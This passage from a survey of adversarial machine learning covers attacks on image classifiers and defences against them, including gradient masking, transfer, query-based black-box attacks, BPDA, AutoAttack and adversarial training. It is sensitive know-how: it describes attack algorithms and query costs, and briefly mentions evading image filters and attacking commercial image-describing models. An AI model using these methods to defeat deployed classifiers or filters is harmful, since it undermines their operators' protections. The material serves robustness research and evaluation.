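The main test was defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The defender trains a network with all its scores divided by a constant, such as 100, before softmax. The defender then trains a second network of the same design to reproduce the first one's probabilities, using the same division. The second network is used without the division.

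To compensate, the second network has learned to produce scores about 100 times larger than usual. A gap of 4 between two classes' scores becomes a gap of 400, and softmax gives the lower-scoring class a probability of about $e^{-400}$. That is too small for a 32-bit number, so the computer rounds it to zero, and the gradient becomes zero too. This is another form of gradient masking, and it stopped earlier attacks because they had no gradient to follow.

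The margin loss is computed without softmax, so its gradient does not vanish. With it, Carlini and Wagner succeeded on 100% of images under the L0, L2 and L∞ norms, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. For random targets, distillation raised the average L2 change from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. The older L-BFGS attack also worked again with the new loss, which suggests that distillation had worked mostly because earlier attacks used a poorly chosen loss.

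### One change for many images and many networks

All these attacks compute a new perturbation for each image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues looked for a single perturbation $v$ that changes the label of most images. Their algorithm goes through a set of photographs one by one. Whenever $v$ does not yet fool the network on a photograph, the algorithm finds the smallest extra change that does, adds it to $v$, and projects the sum back into the budget. With 10,000 ImageNet photographs and an L∞ budget of 10 levels, the resulting perturbations changed the labels of 78% to 94% of 50,000 new photographs, depending on the network. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) notes that a change of this size is often faintly visible. The perturbations also worked on other networks. One made for VGG-19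 changed more than half of the labels on each of five others.

An attacker who cannot see a model's weights can exploit this kind of transfer by crafting adversarial images on a surrogate model. In an early version, the attacker has the target model label a set of images, then trains the surrogate on those labels. If a similar open model exists, the attacker can use it instead.

How well an attack transfers depends heavily on the surrogate. Mądry and colleagues attacked their robust CIFAR-10 network through two other networks of the same design, one trained adversarially and one trained only on clean images. Seven-step PGD on the adversarially trained surrogate lowered the target's accuracy from 87.3% to 64.2%, while the same attack on the other surrogate lowered it only to 86.0%. A direct attack on the target lowered it to 50.0%. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports the same tendency on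 ImageNet, where images made on adversarially trained surrogates lowered the accuracy of other models more than images made on standard ones. Publishing a robust model may therefore help someone attack other models.

Stronger attacks on the surrogate do not always transfer better. Kurakin and colleagues found that multi-step examples transferred somewhat less well than one-step examples. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) attributes this to overfitting, since each further step fits the perturbation more closely to the surrogate. One remedy is to attack several surrogates at once, and *Enhancing Resilience of Deep Learning Networks by Means of Transferable Adversaries* (2020) found that multi-step attacks then transferred easily. Another is to set a high κ in the Carlini–Wagner loss, so that the target label must beat the others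 by a wide margin. Carlini and Wagner used this to make examples on an ordinary network that also fooled a distilled one. A later review, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), sorts such refinements into six classes. By 2026, attackers had also used transfer against commercial models that describe images.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

If the target returns confidence scores, the attacker can do without a surrogate and measure the slopes directly. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, change one pixel value by a small amount $h$ in each direction and compare the losses:

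$$\hat g_i = \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

The symbol $e_i$ stands for a change to value $i$ alone. Each slope takes two queries. For a photograph with 150,528 values, one full gradient requires 301,056 queries, and a ten-step attack requires over 3 million. At 20 milliseconds a query, a single gradient would take about 100 minutes, whereas backpropagation computes all the slopes in one pass.

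Chen and colleagues made the attack practical by estimating the gradient for only 128 randomly chosen values at a time and updating just those. For large images, they searched for a perturbation of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values, and enlarged it to fit. If that was too coarse to succeed, they moved to a finer grid and concentrated on the regions that had changed most.

They set $h$ to 0.0001 on the 0-to-1 scale, about a fortieth of one 8-bit brightness level. Rounding would make the two pictures identical when saved as ordinary 8-bit files, so an attacker on a service that accepts only such files would have to use a larger $h$ and get a less accurate estimate of the slope.

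Other attacks change all the values at once. Mahmood and Rathbun (2021), in *Back in Black*, a survey of 20 black-box attacks, give a typical formula:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{j=1}^{R} \frac{f(x + \mu u_j) - f(x)}{\mu}\, u_j$$

Each $u_j$ is a random direction, and μ is the length of the trial step. Directions in which the loss rises steeply get a large weight in the average. With $R$ = 50 the estimate needs only 51 queries, but it is very rough. Its expected similarity in direction to the true gradient is about $\sqrt{50/150{,}528}$, or 0.02 out of a possible 1. In a space of 3,072 values the similarity is about 0.13, which is another reason to search for low-resolution perturbations and enlarge them.

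### Random search

An attack can also try random changes and keep those that help, without estimating gradients. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of which raises or lowers each colour value by the full ε. The attack then picks a random square, replaces the changes inside it with new ones, again of the full ε up or down in each colour, and submits the image to the model. It keeps the new version if the correct class's lead has shrunk and discards it otherwise, then tries another square. The squares start at 5% of the image's area, about 50 pixels on a side for a 224-by-224 photograph, and get smaller on a fixed schedule.

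Squares suit convolutional networks, whose first layer applies small square filters across the image. Of all the shapes that change a given number of pixels, a square completely covers the most filter positions. In a test on ResNet-50, an ImageNet network, the attack needed an average of 73 queries with squares and 339 with the same number of scattered pixels.

With a budget of 0.05, about 13 levels, and a limit of 10,000 queries, Square Attack did as follows on three ImageNet networks:

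| Network | Average queries | Median queries | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 197 | 24 | 0.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 73 | 11 | 0.0% |
| VGG-16 | 31 | 1 | 0.0% |

The median of 1 means that the opening stripes alone fooled VGG-16 on at least half of the images. The attacks are untargeted, and their budget is larger than the common 8/255. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) found the stripes inefficient against vision transformers, a newer type of network that does not scan the image with small filters.

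Gradient masking cannot mislead an attack that uses no gradient. Mądry and colleagues had trained an MNIST network to resist L∞ changes, and Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked it with L2 changes of up to 2.5. PGD with 100 restarts reduced its accuracy to 36.0%, while a single run of Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%. PGD therefore does not always find nearly the worst case, which is why AutoAttack, a widely used set of robustness tests, includes Square Attack. Score-guided searches can also be used to find visible patches, as in PatchAttack in 2020.

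### When only the label comes back

Small changes to the original image almost never alter the label, so label-only attacks start from an image that the model already labels differently, such as another photograph, and work back towards the original. Testing the halfway point between the two images shows which half contains the class boundary. Repeating the test on that half, and so on for ten queries in total, locates the boundary to within a thousandth of the distance between the images.

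According to *Rewriting the Budget* (2025), the first effective attack using only the model's labels was the Boundary Attack, which takes random steps and keeps those that bring the image closer to the original without restoring the correct label. A later attack, HopSkipJump, makes many tiny random changes to an image at the boundary between the correct label and a wrong one. It averages the changes that produce a wrong label to find a direction away from the correct class, which serves as a rough estimate of the gradient.

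The attacker starts with a misclassified image and uses queries to make the change smaller, so the number of queries depends on how small the change has to be. Mahmood and Rathbun reported in 2021 that the SurFree attack needed 500 queries or fewer. For label-only attacks in general, *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) gives a figure of thousands of queries, compared with dozens for the best score-based attacks, and *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives up to tens of thousands.

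*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) directly compared an attack that used the model's scores with a version of HopSkipJump, which used only its labels. The paper altered images through the compressed representation of an image generator instead of pixel by pixel. After 360 queries, the score-based attack had lowered ResNet-50's accuracy to 20.8%, and HopSkipJump had lowered it to 37.9%. With more queries, accuracy under HopSkipJump rose back to 45.2%, because the added queries brought the images closer to the originals but left them so near the decision boundary that many regained their correct label when saved as 8-bit files.

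Long runs of nearly identical queries may also reveal an attack. Some queries are riskier than others. For example, an attacker trying to get a forbidden picture past a filter may be noticed each time the filter blocks it. *Rewriting the Budget* describes a variant of HopSkipJump that avoids such queries but needs about 10 million queries for every 1,000 risky ones. Attackers can save queries by combining methods. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) describes several attacks that learn likely perturbations from a surrogate and then refine them using the target's answers.

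In the table below, the accuracy figures for weights and surrogates come from Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network under seven-step PGD. The other figures come from different networks and budgets, so they show what an attack requires with each kind of access, but not how the attacks compare in strength.

| What the attacker has | What it provides | Queries to the target | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
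| The weights | The exact gradient | None | Accuracy falls from 87.3% to 50.0% |
| Only a surrogate | The gradient of a similar model | None, if the surrogate already exists | Accuracy falls to 64.2% with a robust surrogate, 86.0% with an ordinary one |
| Confidence scores | A sign of whether each change helped | 31 to 197 on average for Square Attack | Fails on at most 0.3% of images |
| The top label | The position of the class boundary | From 500 or fewer (SurFree, 2021) to tens of thousands | ResNet-50's accuracy is 37.9% after 360 queries, against 20.8% with scores |

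## 2017–2026: training classifiers to resist small changes

Networks trained on one-step attacks had failed against multi-step ones, so Mądry and colleagues put a multi-step attack inside the training itself. Their objective joins the attacker's problem and the trainer's in one formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\ \text{loss}(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training, which lowers the worst-case loss averaged over the training images ($\mathbb{E}$ denotes this average). If an image's worst-case loss is close to zero, no change within the budget can make the network misclassify it.

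### Adversarial training with PGD

Each round of training uses a small batch of images:

1. Add a random change within the budget to each image.
2. Run several steps of PGD against the network's current weights.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images, using their correct labels.
4. Adjust the weights to lower that loss.

The 2014 method also trained on clean images, while this one uses only attacked images. The last step treats each attacked image as fixed, although new weights also change which image is the worst one. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this shortcut because the loss hardly changes with small shifts in the image near its maximum. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum. Neither condition holds here, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

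The main drawback is the extra computation. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of 2 brightness levels each, with a budget of 8 levels. Each step requires a forward and backward pass through the network, as does the weight update, so each batch takes eight gradient computations instead of one. Trainers often use fewer steps on larger images. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested four robust ImageNet networks, all trained with three steps.

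Adversarial training also needs a larger network. The boundary between two classes has to leave room around each training image for every change within the budget, which can make it much more complicated than a boundary that only has to separate the images themselves. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks gave every image the same label, although ordinary training had produced accurate classifiers of the same size.

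Robustness also cost accuracy on clean images. Their large CIFAR-10 network classified 95.2% of these correctly after ordinary training, against 87.3% after adversarial training.

### Defences that hid the gradient

Papers on other defences at the time reported higher robust accuracy with less computation. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on gradient masking, which had also made defensive distillation look strong. Athalye and his co-authors defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, while keeping changes to the images within the limits set by the original papers.

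One of the six, thermometer encoding, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the pixel to 0.69 leaves the code unchanged, so the slope is zero and PGD can't use it to choose a change. Raising it to 0.71 adds another 1, so an attacker can still influence the network but needs another way to find out which changes help.

The attack that Athalye and colleagues devised for such cases is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the image through the real defence to get the network's answer. When computing the gradient backwards, the attacker replaces the jumps with a smooth ramp of roughly the same shape. If the defence $g$ returns an image close to the one it received, as JPEG compression does, the attacker can simply leave it out of the backward pass:

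$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\,\big|_{\,z=g(x)}$$

The resulting slopes are slightly wrong but good enough over many steps. Thermometer encoding had appeared to keep accuracy at 50% under a budget of 0.031, or about 8 levels, but BPDA reduced it to zero. When the encoding was combined with adversarial training, accuracy had appeared to reach 80%, but BPDA reduced it to 30%. This was worse than adversarial training alone, because the network had trained against an attack that the encoding weakened.

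Another defence randomly resized each image and padded its edges before classifying it. The gradient for one random choice of size and padding is a poor guide to attacking the next. Its designers had written that an attack covering many more of these choices would be "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over a sample of random choices at each step of their attack, a technique called expectation over transformation. This reduced the classifier's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

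This kind of false robustness often produces recognisable signs in testing. A one-step attack may do better than one with many steps, or a black-box attack better than a white-box one. Random guessing may find adversarial examples that PGD misses. Allowing larger changes to the images may not help the attacker, or allowing unlimited changes may still leave some images correctly classified. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had shown one of these signs before anyone applied BPDA, with an accuracy of 80% under a white-box attack but only 67% on adversarial images made using another model. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that some defences mask gradients without showing these signs, so their absence proves little.

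Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the claimed accuracy of the two remaining defences, both of which used adversarial training. But even adversarial training can mask gradients. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, cites a 2025 finding that this happens under some settings of TRADES, a popular variant that balances accuracy on clean images against stability under attack.

### A standard set of attacks

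Because any attack may miss some adversarial examples, measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on the true figure. A mathematical proof gives a lower limit, and occasionally the two are close. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists a small CIFAR-10 network with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and a measured one of 32.64%, but the network classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly. For most networks no useful proof is available, so the accuracy of the robustness estimate depends on the quality of the attack.

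*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which tests a defence with four attacks whose settings are fixed or adjust automatically, so that the result would not depend on how well the defence's designers had tuned their own attack.

The first is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. Its initial step size is twice the budget. At intervals, if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the highest loss has stopped rising, the attack halves the step size and returns to the best image so far.

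The second attack uses the same procedure with a different loss. If a network multiplies all its class scores by 100, its labels stay the same, but the usual loss can lose its gradient, as happened with distillation. Croce and Hein divide the lead of the correct class by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores:

$$\text{DLR} = \frac{s_{\text{wrong}} - s_{\text{correct}}}{s_{\text{1st}} - s_{\text{3rd}}}$$

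Here $s_{\text{wrong}}$ is the highest score of any wrong class. The numerator is the correct class's lead with its sign reversed, so the loss rises as that lead shrinks. If the correct class, "banana", scores 9, "toaster" 4 and "lamp" 1, the loss is −5/8, and multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change it. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant, which it aims in turn at each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.

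The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that flips the label, rather than maximizing the loss within the budget. The fourth, Square Attack, is the random search that needs no gradient. AutoAttack counts an image as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 published models without random components. For 48 of them, it found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. One CIFAR-10 network kept 89.48% accuracy under the first attack, none under the second and 35.82% under Square Attack. Adversarially trained networks again lost less accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' network lost only 3 points, from 47.04% to 44.04%.

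*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) built its leaderboard around this test. It uses an L∞ budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The rules exclude models that have zero gradients, make random choices or solve an optimisation problem for each image, because no standard attack is reliable against them. A separate column gives each model's lowest known robust accuracy, including results from attacks designed for that model.

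That column matters at the top of the list. In 2024 a method called MeanSparse added an operation to finished networks that removes small variations in their internal values. AutoAttack scores rose by one to two points. BPDA then reduced accuracy to below what the same networks had without the addition:

| Network | Dataset | Without MeanSparse | With it, under AutoAttack | With it, under BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
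| WideResNet-94-16 | CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

The figures come from RobustBench. They suggest that the gain was gradient masking of the kind found in 2018, on a much smaller scale.

### Purification by diffusion models

A defender can also leave the classifier unchanged and clean each image before classifying it. Early purifiers did badly in the 2018 re-test. PixelDefend used an image-generating model to replace each input with a similar but more probable image, and its designers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary classifier. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to reduce that accuracy to 9%.

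Later purifiers use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images in many small steps. The purifier first adds enough random noise to the input to drown out the attacker's perturbation. The diffusion model then removes the noise, ideally recovering the original image without the perturbation, and the classifier labels the result.

Such a defence is hard to test because computing the exact gradient through every denoising step takes a lot of memory, and the result changes with the random noise. Talluri reports that in 2025 Kassis and colleagues found two errors in earlier tests, which had used incorrect gradients and purified each attacked image only once. If an attacked image fools the system in 30% of runs, a single run will usually classify it correctly, but an attacker who submits it ten times has a 97% chance of at least one success.

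Purifying an image many times and taking the most common label would defeat an attack that works 30% of the time. But even with this kind of vote, the robustness of diffusion purification fell sharply against attacks that used correct gradients and enough random samples. The leaderboard excludes defenses that make random choices, so these systems have no standard score to compare with adversarial training.

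### Robustness in 2026 and its price

The most robust CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench is a WideResNet-94-16 from 2024, trained with 300 million synthetic images. It classifies 93.68% of clean images correctly and 73.71% under attack. An undefended network on the same list classifies 94.78% of clean images correctly and none under attack. The list has no entries later than 2024, but *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, published in June 2026, still ranks the same network first. On ImageNet, with attacks limited to perturbations half as large, Reznik and colleagues report 79.7% clean and 62.3% robust accuracy for a Swin-L transformer, measured on 1,000 images.

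*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the clean accuracy of 186 robust models with that of ordinary ones. It ranks the MeanSparse version of WideResNet-94-16 first, with 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy, but the robust figure is the AutoAttack score from before BPDA was applied. The gaps below are in percentage points of clean accuracy.

| Dataset and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean gap to best ordinary model | Same gap for the ten most robust | Mean gap to similar architecture |
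|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 12.01 | 5.85 | 7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 7.71 | 5.70 | 3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 29.47 | 21.21 | 17.47 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 17.88 | 13.06 | 8.52 |

The gap to the best ordinary model overstates how much robust training lowers accuracy, because that model often has a better architecture. The last column gives a fairer comparison, but for about half of the models Bunzel had to substitute a related architecture. Among exact matches, the average gaps run from 4.0 to 14.0 points. Only two robust models beat their ordinary counterparts, both by 0.4 points or less.

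*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that this training protects mainly against the kind of change used in it. Talluri cites a test of 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When each model faced the attack that worked best against it, accuracy was below random guessing. Training against small changes also leaves out patches, which fall outside any limit set on those changes.

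### Is the loss of accuracy unavoidable?

As a hypothetical example, suppose each image belongs to one of two classes. It has one strong feature that indicates the correct class 95% of the time and 1,000 weak features that are each independently right 55% of the time. An attacker limited to small changes can reverse all the weak features but not the strong one.

A classifier that takes a majority vote of the weak features is right on about 99.9% of clean images and 0.1% of attacked ones. One that uses only the strong feature is right on 95% of both. No classifier can match the first on clean images and the second on attacked ones. The strong feature disagrees with the majority both when an attacker has reversed the weak features and when the strong feature is wrong, and nothing in the image distinguishes the two cases.

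Something similar may happen in real networks. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* describes a finding that networks trained against PGD tend to use only features that correlate strongly with the correct label. They would therefore lose any accuracy that weaker features provide.

However, the example depends on the strong feature being wrong 5% of the time. Croce and colleagues use perturbation budgets meant to leave the correct label unchanged, so a classifier that always recognised what was in the picture would be both accurate and robust. For such images, the question is whether a network can learn to do this from the available data.

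More training data has helped a great deal. The networks below all have the WideResNet-70-16 architecture, and none was trained on additional real photographs. The figures are from RobustBench.

| Year | Synthetic training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2021 | 1 million | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 2021 | 100 million | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | 50 million, from better diffusion models | 93.25% | 70.69% |

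The two columns rose together, so robustness can improve without lowering clean accuracy. Training methods also changed between the rows, so the images may not account for all of the improvement. The last row suggests that the quality of the images matters more than their number. Diffusion models have so far been more useful for making training images than for purifying inputs.

Making a network larger improves its robust accuracy more than its clean accuracy. One 2021 method used 100 million synthetic images to train networks of three sizes. From the smallest to the largest, robust accuracy rose from 58.50% to 66.10%, while clean accuracy rose from 87.35% to 88.74%.

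Near the top of the list, higher clean accuracy again comes with lower robust accuracy. One entry from 2024, which combines an ordinary network with a robust WideResNet-70-16, reaches 95.23% clean accuracy and 68.06% robust accuracy. That is 2 points higher on clean images than the 2023 network in the table, but 2.6 points lower under attack. Comparisons with undefended networks also make the robust ones look better, because an ordinary network could train on the synthetic images too. Much of the loss in clean accuracy measured around 2020 came from too little data, but nobody has shown that more data and larger networks can remove all of it.

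Robust networks also have not learned to recognise objects as people do. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each designed so that two robust ImageNet networks confidently disagreed about it, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. They used four networks in all, and each matched people's choices about half the time on the pictures made with it. The average had to be 50%, because exactly one network in each pair agrees with any given answer, but no network did clearly better than the others. In a fairer comparison, 17 robust networks that were not used to make the pictures agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

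## 2014–2026: why such small changes work

Researchers still disagree about why small changes fool networks, although adversarial training works without an explanation. The main proposed causes are the way networks compute, the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, and patterns in the training images that people do not notice.

### Are networks too linear?

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the power of small changes to linearity, because a linear score adds up the effects of thousands of tiny pixel changes. Many image networks consist of linear pieces. Their usual unit, the ReLU, outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches between the two, the network's scores are an exactly linear function of the pixels. If the explanation is right in its simplest form, an image and its attacked version should lie in the same linear piece.

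Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested this prediction. They took the straight line from each test image to its FGSM version and computed every point where the network passes from one linear region to the next. The attack line crossed many regions, and more than a random line of the same length, with a median ratio of 1.36 on MNIST and 1.78 on CIFAR-10. Along the attack line, the gradient differed from its value at the original image by more than 250% on average.

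The simple form is therefore wrong, but a weaker form could still be true. A line with many slight bends can still be nearly straight, and an attack can work as long as the loss keeps rising. A gradient that grew to 3.5 times its length without changing direction would also count as a 250% difference.

Another of their results fits less well with the 2014 account and its recommendation to defend networks by making them more nonlinear. On CIFAR-10, the attack line crossed 1.48 times as many regions in an ordinary network as in one trained against PGD, and 3.37 times as many as in one trained with another robust method, DiffAI. On MNIST, however, the PGD-trained network had slightly more regions than the ordinary one. A linear function is easy to attack only if its slopes are steep, so a robust network can be more linear than an ordinary one if it is also flatter.

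Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, proved that small changes to the input can flip the sign of the score in networks with random weights. They scale each input so that an image with $d$ values has length $\sqrt{d}$. The score and the length of its gradient then stay about the same size as $d$ grows, so a step of roughly fixed length along the gradient flips the score's sign. An image with 150,528 values has length 388, so a step of length 1 changes it by about 0.26%. As $d$ grows, the probability that the step flips the sign approaches 1, and the size of the step relative to the image approaches zero.

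The proof requires the score to be nearly linear only along the gradient. It applies to random fully connected networks of any width, so even an untrained network can be vulnerable to a single gradient step. The theorem does not explain why the weakness remains after a network is trained for accuracy.

### Is every image close to a boundary?

Suppose a classifier sorts images of noise by whether their average brightness is above one half. If an image has 150,528 values, each picked at random between 0 and 1, the average is almost always very close to one half. Changing every value by 0.0007, a fifth of one brightness level, moves a typical image to the classifier's boundary. That is an L2 distance of 0.29, while two such images are typically 158 apart.

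This effect, called concentration of measure, does not depend on the boundary being so simple. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, discuss a theorem by Shafahi and colleagues about any classifier that assigns a class less than half of all possible images. An image from that class is either misclassified already or within an L2 distance ε of an image with a different label, with probability at least

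$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

Here $U$ is the highest density that the class reaches in the space of images. For uniform noise, $U$ is 1, so with ε = 1 the probability is at least 99.3%. In an image with 150,528 values, a change of size 1 averages about two thirds of a brightness level per value.

Unlike noise, a class of photographs may occupy only a tiny part of the space, which makes $U$ enormous. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume of a class by fitting a box around all its images and writing the box's volume as $e^{-\lambda n}$, where $n$ is the number of values in an image. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 pixels on a side to 2.91 at 96. With λ at 2.91, the theorem guarantees nothing until the typical change to a value reaches about 96% of the brightness range. The estimate relied on flipped, cropped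 and filtered copies of 300 photographs per class, so the true volumes may be larger, but they would have to be vastly larger for the guarantee to cover small changes.

Attacks nevertheless became easier as images grew. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank the same pictures to four sizes, from 64 to 400 pixels on a side, and trained 16 models at each size, some of them adversarially. The mean squared change per value needed to fool the models on 90% of the images fell as the resolution rose. Forcing a chosen wrong label took only a little more change than forcing any wrong label, and this gap also narrowed at higher resolutions. So dimension matters in practice, although the theorem's assumptions fail. It is still unclear whether the reason lies in the images or in the design of the networks.

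Even if a boundary were guaranteed to be nearby, that would not explain why attackers find it so easily. In the brightness example, as with any linear score on 150,528 values, a random step typically has only about 1/388 the effect of the best one. Montanari and Wu point out more generally that geometry can explain why adversarial examples are everywhere, but not why FGSM finds them with one gradient.

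A newer geometric explanation is that the region a network assigns to each class extends in nearly every direction, so it is close to almost any image. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random noise and followed the gradient until a network gave a chosen class more than 90% confidence. They repeated this many times and estimated the number of dimensions in which the resulting images varied. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, it was about 3,060 out of 3,072, whereas real photographs of one class vary in about 10. Across 18 networks, the number of dimensions fell as robust accuracy rose, down to about 250 for the most robust.

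That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. The search starts from noise, which varies in every dimension. If a tiny change is enough to reach 90% confidence, the final images will still vary like noise. The high count may therefore be partly a result of the network being easy to fool.

### Patterns that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause in the data. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst allowed change:

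$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A fragile feature ("non-robust" in the paper) meets the first condition but not the second. Ordinary training rewards accuracy alone, so a network will use fragile features as readily as robust ones. On this view, an attack on a photograph of a dog adds real evidence for "cat" that people cannot see.

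Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by training on images that look mislabelled:

1. Take a training photograph, such as a dog, and choose a target class, such as "cat".
2. Add a small perturbation that makes an ordinary network answer "cat". To a person, the picture still shows a dog.
3. Label the picture "cat" and add it to a new training set.
4. Train a new network on this set alone, then test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

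If the perturbations only exploited quirks of the original network, the new one should learn nothing that helps with ordinary photographs. It learned a good deal:

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, target chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, one fixed target for each original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

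Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the strongest evidence because the visible content there would teach a network the wrong labels. If every dog is labeled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will classify the dogs in the test set as cats.

They also built a training set with the fragile features mostly removed. For each photograph, they started from an unrelated picture and altered it until an adversarially trained network's last internal layer responded to it as it did to the photograph. A new network trained on these pictures in the ordinary way was accurate and fairly robust. When they built the set with an ordinary network instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness.

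Fragile features would also explain transfer, because networks trained on similar photographs should learn similar ones. A perturbation that changes those features for one network will then change them for another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-target images, which they had made with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these images were also the ones that, when trained normally, were fooled most often by attacks on the ResNet-50.

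### Objections and the reply

Other researchers published responses in the online journal *Distill*. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the perturbations also contained faint traces of robust features. He trained a linear classifier restricted to ten provably robust features. After training on the random-target images, it reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so some of the 63.3% may come from such traces. After training on the fixed-target images, it reached 6.81%, worse than guessing, so the objection does not apply to the 43.7%.

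Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built attacks that seem to use no shared features at all. Each step pushed one network towards the target class while keeping ten other networks on the correct label. He then repeated the mislabelling experiment, shifting every class to the next one. These are the results for an L∞ budget of 8/255:

| Attack | Fools the network under attack | Fools a newly trained network | Accuracy after training on the attacked images, by correct labels | The same, by shifted labels |
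|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fooled the network they targeted almost every time, but they did not transfer to other networks. A new network trained on the perturbed images learned nothing useful from the perturbations and instead learned to match the visible content to the shifted labels.

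He also showed that a network can become vulnerable even when the data contain no fragile features. He trained a network to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. On a scale from −1 to 1, a simple linear classifier resists changes of up to 0.9 on this task. The network was robust after one pass through the data. After it had been trained until it memorised nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 was enough to change its answer on almost every test image.

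In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team accepted that some adversarial examples are bugs of this kind. They claimed that fixing such bugs would not be enough, because networks would still use fragile features. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's attacks fit their account of transfer, since perturbations from which networks learned nothing also failed to transfer.

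Engstrom and colleagues' reply is convincing on that point, but less so when they add that networks trained on the fixed-target images follow the fragile features more than the visible content. In Nakkiran's PGD experiment above, the new network matched the shifted labels more often than the correct ones. With an L2 attack, it matched the correct labels more often (33.2%) than the shifted ones (27.3%), so the balance depends on the attack.

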